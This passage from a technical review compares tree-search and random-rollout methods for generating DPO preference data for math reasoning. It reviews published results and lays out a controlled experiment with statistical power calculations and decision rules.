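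They trained with eight combinations of learning rate and β, for five epochs (passes through the data) each. The table gives the best DPO score for each method, with the average over the five epochs of the best combination in parentheses:

| Data | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 76.1% | 48.2% |
| Temperature sampling | 77.6% (76.8%) | 52.2% (49.6%) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 77.6% (74.5%) | 50.8% (48.1%) |
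| Tree search | 77.8% (77.3%) | 49.2% (42.8%) |
| DTS | 81.2% (79.3%) | 52.4% (50.2%) |

The best scores are biased upward because they were selected using the test problems themselves. Each method produced 40 versions of the model, from eight combinations of learning rate and β over five epochs, and the table reports the highest score among them. The best scores on the two tests also come from different versions. With temperature sampling, the learning rate and β that gave 52.2% on MATH-500 never gave more than 75.8% on GSM8K, which is below the untrained model's score.

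When both methods used the same learning rate and β, DTS beat temperature sampling in seven of the eight combinations on GSM8K but in only three on MATH-500. Its overall lead on MATH-500, 52.4% to 52.2%, is a difference of one problem. DTS also lost its advantage on GSM8K when the test prompt included five worked examples, scoring 85.8% to temperature sampling's 86.0%. A few examples may therefore supply some of what the model learned from DTS.

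Tree search did about as well as temperature sampling on GSM8K, but worse on MATH-500 in seven of the eight combinations. With longer training, accuracy fell from 49.2% after the second epoch to 37.8% after the fifth. It fell more steeply with SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, and ended at 9.0%. Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that the search pairs contain conflicting signals, but they did not isolate the cause.

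The ranking also depended on the training method. With ORPO, another variant that combines preference training with fine-tuning, search had the best GSM8K score of the four methods at 79.0%, compared with 77.2% for DTS.

These results are weak evidence about tree search in general because the search was so small. It ran two simulations to a depth of one, far below the usual budgets for mathematics. With only two simulations, the search had hardly any earlier results to guide where it sampled next. The tree also consisted of turns in a dialogue rather than steps in a solution.

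Other differences also affect the comparison. Temperature sampling used a much higher temperature than tree search. Temperature sampling produced 1,097 pairs, DTS 1,293 and search 1,586, each from a different number of problems. The share of problems that passed the filter was 30% for temperature sampling, 23% for search and 17% for DTS.

Dokmeci and colleagues estimate that search uses 4.85 times as many tokens as temperature sampling, and DTS 1.03 times as many. They count 2,336 tokens for the eight model calls in a search and 482 for temperature sampling. But the 482 tokens cover only one solution and its prompt, and temperature sampling produced five solutions per problem, which would take about 2,400 tokens. If one search produced all five of the search method's solutions to a problem, as the description of the method suggests, search and temperature sampling use about the same number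 of tokens.

The study gives some support to assigned strategies on easy word problems. It does not show that a properly sized tree search performs worse or uses more compute than random rollouts.

### More correct solutions for the same tokens

Li and colleagues compared FastMCTS with independent sampling using the same number of tokens for each, which makes their result more useful for judging efficiency. On hard English problems, FastMCTS produced about 70% more correct solutions.

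FastMCTS stays at nodes where nearly all completions succeed or fail, and it keeps the text of every completion. It also changes how much the search explores by multiplying the constant *c* in the UCT formula by the node's success rate. The constant is three times as large at a node where 75% of completions succeed as at one where 25% do, so the search tries many branches when most of them work and concentrates on the best ones when few do.

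To test these changes, Li and colleagues generated 25 solutions for each of 300 competition problems with each method:

| Sampling | Problems solved at least once | Correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 61.3% | 7.22 |
| FastMCTS | 61.7% | 7.95 |
| FastMCTS without the staying rule | 55.9% | 7.59 |
| FastMCTS without adjusted exploration | 61.7% | 7.28 |

With equal numbers of solutions, the search found only 10% more correct ones, compared with 70% more in the English experiment. The token savings explain only part of this difference. In the English experiment, the search settings give only slightly more solutions per problem than independent sampling (33 compared with 30), but the success rate differed more, at about 18% with search and 12% without it. The benefit of search therefore seems to vary a lot between problem sets.

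The ablation also shows that search can reduce coverage. Without the staying rule, FastMCTS found more correct solutions in total than independent sampling but solved fewer problems, because the additional solutions were to problems it could already solve.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the correct English solutions, with at most 16 per problem, and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks:

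| Training | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuning on independent solutions | 197,000 | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuning on search solutions | 288,000 | 55.6% |
| Search solutions, then Branch-DPO | 152,000 additional pairs | 56.6% |

The search dataset was almost 50% larger, but size does not explain the whole lead. When the search data was limited to five solutions per problem, it had only 132,000 examples, and the model trained on it still reached 54.8%.

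The model trained on search data had an average lead of 2.9 points, but about three quarters of that came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. It solved three more problems on each. Its lead on the other six benchmarks averaged one point.

A second experiment with Chinese problems found a smaller difference. The search data had 502,000 examples and the independent data 305,000. The model trained on search data solved one more of the 69 problems from the 2024 Chinese college entrance exam and scored half a point higher on CMATH, a test of elementary mathematics.

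Branch-DPO, the last stage in the table, uses up to five pairs from each search tree. If several completions of a step all failed, Li and colleagues treat that step as bad and pair it with a sibling step that led to a correct answer. If the sibling steps had only one completion each, Li and colleagues pair the whole branches instead, because one failure is not enough to show that a step is bad.

The DPO stage added one point to the average. It was the only part of the study that trained on preference pairs, and it used only the search data. Li and colleagues could also have run DPO on the independent samples, since thirty solutions to a problem often include both correct and incorrect ones. Because they did not, the extra point may simply be the benefit of adding DPO. The paper's abstract reports a 3.9% lead for the search data, which corresponds to the difference between 56.6% and 52.7%,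 but the search model in that comparison had an additional training stage.

Some of the gain may also come from the varied worked examples in the prompts, which Li and colleagues report using only for the search.

### Choosing pairs carefully or at random

A developer can also add structure after generation, by choosing which responses to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves online DPO. It studies selection rather than search, since both methods it compares choose from complete responses the policy has already generated.

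In the random version, the judge labels randomly chosen pairs. The alternative, active preference learning, is meant to pick the most informative comparisons. It first selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by entropy, and then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. Both versions had the same number of labels and training steps.

Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. On harmlessness, they tested three models with four judges, running each combination with three random seeds. Active and random selection each had the higher average win rate against the starting model in six of the 12 combinations. With the two stronger judges, random selection was ahead in five of six combinations. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini as the judge, where random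 selection won 85% of comparisons and active selection won 66%.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds rather than 9.

Active selection's one advantage was that it prevented some training failures. When Gemma-2B was trained with DeBERTa, a weak judge, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. Results varied enormously across the random runs, which suggests that some collapsed while others were fine. With the stronger judges, neither method led to such collapses.

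The failures also show how misleading a win rate can be. In one run with Gemma-2B, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge's win rate had still risen above 70%. Researchers who compare sampling methods using only the training judge could mistake this kind of collapse for progress.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because fresh responses from a capable model contain plenty of useful comparisons. If that is also true of reasoning, random rollouts will be hard for tree search to beat. But the researchers tested only one selection method and no reasoning tasks. Reasoning may differ because useful pairs can be scarce on hard problems, whereas a judge can almost always find something to compare in two responses to a general instruction.

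### Indirect evidence from reinforcement learning

Some comparisons at equal generation budgets come from reinforcement learning. They are indirect evidence about DPO, because in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new trajectories throughout training and the loss is different.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces Tree-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents that answer questions with a search engine. Tree-GRPO begins with several independent trajectories, then picks random steps in them and samples new endings from those steps. Unlike MCTS, it does not use earlier scores to decide where to branch.

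A new ending from a random step takes about half as much compute as a full trajectory on average. With the compute for four full trajectories, the method could sample two full ones and add two new endings to each, giving six trajectories instead of four. Starting from fewer full trajectories would give even more for the same compute, but the resulting trajectories would share more text and explore fewer approaches.

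The Tree-GRPO paper reports consistent improvements over independent sampling on 11 question-answering datasets and with several model sizes. With Qwen2.5-3B, the method did better than independent sampling with a quarter of the budget. This is a much clearer advantage for trees than any of the DPO studies found.

However, Tree-GRPO changes both the sampling and how credit is assigned. It compares each trajectory with all attempts at the same question, as GRPO usually does, and also with the other trajectories in the same tree. The improvement could come from the additional trajectories, the more precise credit assignment, or both.

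The second comparison is close to step-level DPO on sibling pairs, except in how it weights them. Tree-GRPO's weight is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the branch point leads to success, so it is largest when success and failure are equally likely. DPO's weight depends instead on how the policy ranks the two continuations.

The agent tasks may also favor trees. An agent's trajectory has clear steps, each with a thought, an action and a result, and a tree can reuse the early steps without repeating their searches. In a mathematical solution, the boundaries between steps are less clear, and reusing early steps only saves generating their text again.

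The paper also notes that MCTS can't generate all its trajectories in parallel, because each decision about where to sample depends on earlier results. This slows down online training, where the policy can't update until the trajectories are ready. It matters less for an offline DPO dataset, because a developer can run searches on thousands of problems at once. Li and colleagues did this with FastMCTS to keep their hardware busy.

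## How to test whether the sampling method causes the gain

A small team could use a 7-billion-parameter model, a few thousand math problems with known answers, and four GPUs to run a better-controlled comparison than the published ones. The hard part is changing the sampler while keeping everything else the same.

### What changes along with the sampler

Switching from random rollouts to tree search usually changes at least eight other things:

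| What changes | How it could affect the result | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | More training data | Draw the same number of pairs for each dataset |
| Problems covered | More varied or harder training problems | Use the same problems, with equally many pairs from each |
| Contrast | Clearer or subtler comparisons | Use the same mix of score gaps |
| Length | The model learns to write more or less | Use the same mix of length differences |
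| Scorer | More accurate labels | Label everything with one verifier or judge |
| Judge calls | Averaged scores contain less noise | Judge each response in a pair equally often |
| Example prompts | Worked examples or hints improve the solutions | Use the same prompt text for every sampler |
| Tuning effort | More chances to find good training settings | Try the same settings for every dataset |

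A test should account for the number of pairs and the number of problems separately. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), DPO on 97 pairs slightly raised a small sonnet-writing model's score on a measure of text overlap, by 0.19 points, while DPO on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts gave no improvement.

The choice of sampler would still matter with more data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that the best policy under the DPO loss depends on the sampling distribution even with unlimited data, unless the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A verifier that always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one doesn't fit that model, because the model never gives a preference a probability of exactly 1.

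### Four arms

The experiment has four arms, or versions, which differ in how they produce the pairs:

- **Rollouts:** The policy writes every solution independently, starting from the prompt.
- **Random tree:** The policy writes a few complete solutions, then new endings from randomly chosen steps in them. Scores have no influence on where the tree branches.
- **Search:** MCTS uses the scores so far to decide where to branch.
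- **Re-paired search:** This arm takes the solutions from Search and pairs each correct one with an incorrect one from a different branch.

In Random tree and Search, each pair consists of two complete solutions that diverge at one node. Using complete solutions makes the re-pairing possible, because a single step only makes sense after its own prefix.

Suppose that a tree has sibling pairs at two nodes in different branches. At one node, a correct solution *c*₁ and an incorrect solution *r*₁ share 300 tokens. At the other, *c*₂ and *r*₂ share a different 300 tokens. Re-pairing swaps the incorrect solutions to give the pairs *c*₁ with *r*₂ and *c*₂ with *r*₁, which share only the text before the two branches split. The swap keeps the same four solutions and scores, and it needs no new text. Trees with pairs at only one node don't allow a swap, so the team should leave them out of both Search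 and Re-paired search when it compares the two.

The differences between the arms then separate the possible causes:

| Difference in score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Search minus Random tree | Guidance from scores |
| Random tree minus Rollouts | Branching, including the shared prefixes it creates |
| Search minus Re-paired search | Shared prefixes |
| Re-paired search minus Rollouts | The change in the solutions themselves |

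Suppose the trained models score 60.0% with Rollouts, 61.5% with Random tree, 62.0% with Search and 60.5% with Re-paired search. Search leads Rollouts by two points. Branching accounts for 1.5 of those points and guidance for only 0.5, so a developer could skip MCTS and branch at random. Removing the shared prefixes lowers the score by 1.5 points, so most of the benefit comes from how the solutions are paired.

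Preference pairs that share a prefix give a more focused training signal, but they also risk likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less probable. Recording the probability of the chosen responses during training would show whether this happens.

There is a precedent for separating branching from guidance. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* compared independent sampling with trees that branch at random or evenly spaced points. For the same number of tokens, both kinds of tree were more likely to find at least one correct solution. A second test compared branching rules at a fixed budget:

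| Where the tree branches | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Random points | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced points | 13.3% |
| Steps that receive the most attention from the model | 14.7% |
| Highest-entropy sentences | 17.3% |

Simple branching helped, and choosing branch points well helped more. Branching at high-entropy tokens, a popular rule, did worse than branching at evenly spaced points. But these figures measure how well each sampler finds solutions, and the ranking might change if the samplers were compared by the performance of models trained on their pairs.

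### Why the experiment needs two budgets

The arms should be compared once with equal numbers of generated tokens and once with equal numbers of pairs.

In the equal-token comparison, every sampler gets the same generation budget, and training uses all of its pairs under a fixed pairing rule. This comparison shows whether structured sampling is worth the tokens it uses. The token count has to include completions that only serve to estimate step values. The Rollouts arm should also use its whole token budget, so if the tree for a problem takes as many tokens as 20 complete solutions, Rollouts should get 20 solutions for that problem. Judge calls and GPU hours need separate counts.

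A sampling method that does better at one budget may not do better at another, so *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists results separately by the number of tokens and tool calls allowed per prompt. A small team could do the same with two budgets, such as the equivalent of 8 and 32 rollouts.

In the equal-pairs comparison, every dataset covers the same problems and has the same number of pairs for each problem. This tests whether a sampling method produces better individual pairs. Kim and colleagues matched only the number of prompts, while this comparison also uses the same prompts.

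Using identical prompts excludes problems for which only one method produces a pair. Suppose that out of 8,000 problems, Rollouts produces a pair for 4,000 and Search for 5,000, with 3,800 in common. The equal-pairs comparison uses only those 3,800 and leaves out the 1,200 for which only Search produces a pair. These may be the hard problems that make search worthwhile, and they count only in the equal-token comparison.

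### Matching contrast and length

The team needs to match the score gap between chosen and rejected responses only when the scores are more detailed than right or wrong. It can then group the pairs by the size of the gap and draw the same number from each group for every arm of the experiment.

The same gap in judge scores can reflect different gaps in quality. With the noise levels in the earlier examples, a 2-point gap in scores means an expected true gap of 1 point for independent solutions but only 0.4 for siblings. To correct for this, the team can have the judge score the selected responses again and match the pairs on the new scores, which weren't used to select them.

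For length, the team should match the difference in tokens between the chosen and rejected responses. A shared prefix doesn't change this difference. Three ranges may be enough: the chosen response is more than 50 tokens shorter than the rejected one, within 50 tokens of its length, or more than 50 tokens longer.

Matching can also remove part of the effect being tested. If tree search produces pairs with less contrast, a matched dataset no longer represents tree search as a developer would use it. The team should therefore run the equal-pairs comparison first without matching, then with it. If one method's advantage disappears after matching, differences in contrast or length explain it.

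### Controls

**Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone** shows whether search helps by providing better solutions or better comparisons. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that better solutions alone could produce a gain. If Search leads Rollouts by the same margin in fine-tuning as in DPO, the solutions probably explain the lead. Search and Re-paired search have the same chosen responses, so they need only one fine-tuning run between them.

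**Shuffled labels** reveal faults in the experiment itself. The team swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and trains as usual. If *m* is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses, the average loss for a pair with a random label is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss is lowest at *m* = 0, where the policy starts, so training does not push the model in any consistent direction. If the score still rises by two points, something other than the preferences caused the gain, such as a difference in how the team tested the models. The control only works with plain DPO, because an added fine-tuning term would still train the model to imitate whichever response is labeled "chosen".

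Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used a similar control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained models to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with real rewards cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards led to no improvement.

**An equal search over training settings** keeps one arm from winning because its settings happen to suit it. Kim and colleagues trained on every dataset for one epoch with the same learning rate, but the same settings may not suit both kinds of data equally well. Sibling pairs train on less text and may work best with a different β. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) searches more thoroughly, testing at least six values of β with several learning rates each for most of the training methods it compares. A small team could try three values of β with three learning rates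 each for both arms. It should choose among them using validation problems that are separate from the final test.

The final evaluation should use a verifier where possible. If it needs a judge, the judge should come from a different model family than the judge that selected the pairs, because the policy may have learned the first judge's biases. The team should also run general benchmarks, because a model can have a high win rate even when its general abilities have declined. With Qwen3-1.7B and a weak judge, Oh and colleagues measured a 98% win rate after training on random pairs, but benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

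The evaluation should also test safety, including resistance to jailbreaks and the rate of sycophantic agreement, which rose in Olmo 3 after DPO.

Every model should also go through the same test script. *What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 23.6 points with thinking mode on. The team should choose the decoding method, token limit and answer-extraction rule before it trains anything.

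Accuracy in one attempt can also hide a loss of coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in several attempts. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *What Broke & Why*, accuracy in one attempt rose by about two points while coverage in 64 attempts fell by about three. If a model gets *c* correct answers in *n* attempts at a problem, an unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

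$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two of 16 attempts are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is 77%. This measure matters here because tree search is mainly expected to help with problems the policy rarely solves.

### How many test problems

On 500 problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 0.022$$

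or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points in either direction, which is wider than most of the leads reported for tree search.

Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because problems that both models solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. The usual test for this, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, is McNemar's test, which uses only the problems on which the models disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of problems it needs. If *d* is the share of problems on which the models disagree and δ is the true difference in accuracy, the formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

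$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose that two models disagree on 20% of problems, with one model alone correct on 10.5% and the other alone correct on 9.5%. The difference is one point, and detecting it takes

$$N=\frac{7.84\times(0.20-0.0001)}{0.0001}\approx 15{,}700$$

problems. If each model answered a separate set of problems, each set would need about 39,000. Larger differences take far fewer problems:

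| True difference | Problems needed when the models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 620 |

Kotawala shows that three of five widely used formulas and programs for calculating the number of problems needed give half the correct number if the user adjusts their output for paired data in the obvious way. In one example, they give 515 problems instead of 1,028.

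Averaging several answers per problem can reduce the number of problems needed, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this. Averaging eight answers per problem would cut 15,700 problems to about 2,000 if all the disagreement between the models came from randomness in their answers. The actual saving would be smaller because some disagreement reflects real differences in which problems each model can solve.

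Related problems provide less information than independent ones, so writing ten variants of every problem doesn't make a test ten times as informative. On MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from 14 subjects, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably. The number rose to six after accounting for similarities between questions in the same subject.

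Testing more comparisons also requires more problems. If the team tests three differences between arms and divides the 5% significance level among them, it needs about 20,900 problems to detect a one-point difference, instead of 15,700. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) handles paired tests, related problems and multiple comparisons. In a ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant after correction.

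### How many training runs

A large test can show that one trained model is better than another, but the difference may be due to luck in training. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as the order of the training examples. Adding test problems makes the measurement of each model more precise but doesn't reduce this variation.

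Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times on the same data and changed only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was wider than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. Other studies found much less variation:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning on code, and less than 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter ones.
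- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports 0.2 to 1.0 points on MATH500 for a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, and 1.2 to 2.0 on AIME 2024.
- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made models less sensitive to the seed, but the study measured political opinions rather than accuracy.

These differences are too large for a team to borrow a figure from another experiment. The team should first train the Rollouts arm several times and measure the variation. Three runs give only a rough estimate. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs can also make the variation look too small. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, the first three runs happened to agree closely, and 17 more runs widened the confidence interval.

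If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect, *What Broke & Why* gives the number of runs per arm as

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a σ of 5 points, each arm needs 16 runs to detect a five-point difference, 44 to detect a three-point difference and 99 to detect a two-point difference. With a σ of 1 point, four runs per arm are enough to detect a two-point difference, though the formula gives slightly too few runs when the number is this small.

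Reducing the variation between seeds can take less compute than adding runs. In one comparison in *What Broke & Why*, the model with 4-bit weights varied a third as much as the 16-bit version, so the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about seven.

Using the same seeds in every arm may also help, because the team can then compare the arms seed by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this with five seeds to measure the gain from DPO over fine-tuning. But matching the seeds did not reduce the noise in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), which compares two reinforcement learning methods with three shared seeds. The gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The two methods' own scores had standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.34, so with unrelated seeds the gains would be expected to have a standard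 deviation of about 0.47.

A comparison of samplers should generate a new dataset for each run, using a different seed for both sampling and training. If all five runs use one dataset, the measured variation leaves out chance differences in the solutions the sampler finds.

Problems and runs contribute separately to the uncertainty. The table assumes that models from different arms disagree on 20% of problems and that σ is 1 point. It also assumes, cautiously, that extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems:

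| Test problems | Runs per arm | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 6.9 points |
| 500 | 5 | 5.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 15,700 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 15,700 | 5 | 2.0 points |

A small team could reasonably use five runs per arm and the 5,000 test problems of the full MATH benchmark. This setup could detect a lead of two or three points but would probably miss one of half a point.

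### What the experiment would cost

The equal-token comparison needs three datasets, since Re-paired search uses the same text as Search, and the equal-pairs comparison needs four. Training on each dataset five times takes 35 runs. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses from Rollouts and Search adds ten, shuffled labels add five, and trying nine settings for each of the four arms adds 36, for a total of 86.

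At the speed of Tu and colleagues' experiment on four GPUs, the 86 runs would take about 86 hours. Sampling 15 datasets would take up to another 38 hours, bringing the total to about five days. Testing the models, matching contrast and trying a second token budget would take more time. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per solution would need many times more compute.

### A preregistered test from another field

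*Equal-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search versus Randomized-Restart List Scheduling for DAG Workflows* (Zhang, 2026) is a useful model for such an experiment, although it does not involve language models. The problem is to schedule tasks on several processors so that they finish as early as possible, when some tasks must wait for others.

Zhang compared MCTS with a method that builds complete schedules at random and keeps the best one. Both could build and evaluate 2,048 schedules per problem. Zhang fixed the analysis before collecting the data, used 96 new problems for the main test, and checked all 768 final schedules with a separate program.

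On the 72 problems that left room for improvement, the schedules from MCTS took 2.88% longer on average than those from random restarts (95% confidence interval 2.15% to 3.62%). The MCTS schedules were shorter on seven problems, tied on seven and longer on 58. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.07%, which is smaller than the difference observed.

Several follow-up tests show what else can go wrong in such a comparison:

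- **Unequal starts:** MCTS began with a good schedule from a standard method, and random restarts did not. With a budget of one schedule, MCTS was therefore 1.87% ahead, but it had fallen behind by a budget of four. Giving both methods the same start left MCTS 2.93% behind at the full budget.
- **A faulty search:** Zhang expected MCTS to spread its attempts almost evenly over the options. In fact, an error in the values made it return mostly to the first option it had tried.
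- **A different search rule:** With the standard UCT formula, MCTS was only 0.26% behind, and the confidence interval ran from 0.71% behind to 0.23% ahead. Most of the original deficit therefore came from one particular version of MCTS.

A team testing DPO data could take similar precautions. It should give every arm the same worked examples, plot results against the sampling budget, and check how often the search visits each branch. If Search performs worse, the team should try another standard search rule before concluding that tree search doesn't help.

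We can't predict from Zhang's result what would happen with DPO. In scheduling, only the best schedule counts, and making many independent attempts is a good way to find a very good one. DPO also needs informative failures, and its final score comes from the trained model's performance. Zhang's study used small artificial problems and counted schedules rather than measuring computing time.

Fixing the plan in advance is valuable because plausible predictions often fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that the 15,607 training examples with the best-structured reasoning would beat a random selection of the same size by more than two points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

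### Decision rules

Before training, the team should decide how large a gain would justify the extra complexity. With a threshold of two points, it could interpret the results as follows:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Search leads Rollouts by at least two points at equal tokens, and the confidence interval excludes zero | Search is worth using for this model and task |
| The confidence interval for Search's lead at equal tokens lies entirely below two points | Rollouts are the better choice because they are simpler |
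| Search leads at equal tokens, but the arms are practically equal at equal pairs | Search helps through yield, by producing more pairs or covering more problems |
| Search leads at equal pairs, but the lead disappears after matching contrast | Contrast explains the lead, so selecting rollout pairs with the same contrast should work as well |
| Search leads at equal pairs but not at equal tokens | Each pair is better, but not by enough to pay for the search |
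| Search and Random tree are practically equal, and both lead Rollouts | Branching helps, but guidance from scores is unnecessary |
| Search leads Re-paired search | Shared prefixes help |

Two methods should count as "practically equal" only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within two points of zero. An interval from −1.5 to 1.0 points meets this standard and rules out a worthwhile gain. An interval from −1 to 4 points is inconclusive because it includes both zero and a large benefit, so more runs are needed.

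Each conclusion about two arms needs a direct comparison between them. Even if Search has a statistically significant lead over Rollouts and Random tree does not, the difference between Search and Random tree may still be due to chance.

If search outperforms random rollouts with the same number of pairs but not with the same number of generated tokens, it can still be useful when generating text costs much less than labeling it. For example, if experts have to check every pair, a developer may be willing to generate five times as much text to get better pairs. If search helps only by yielding more pairs, sampling more rollouts on hard problems may be a simpler way to get the same benefit.
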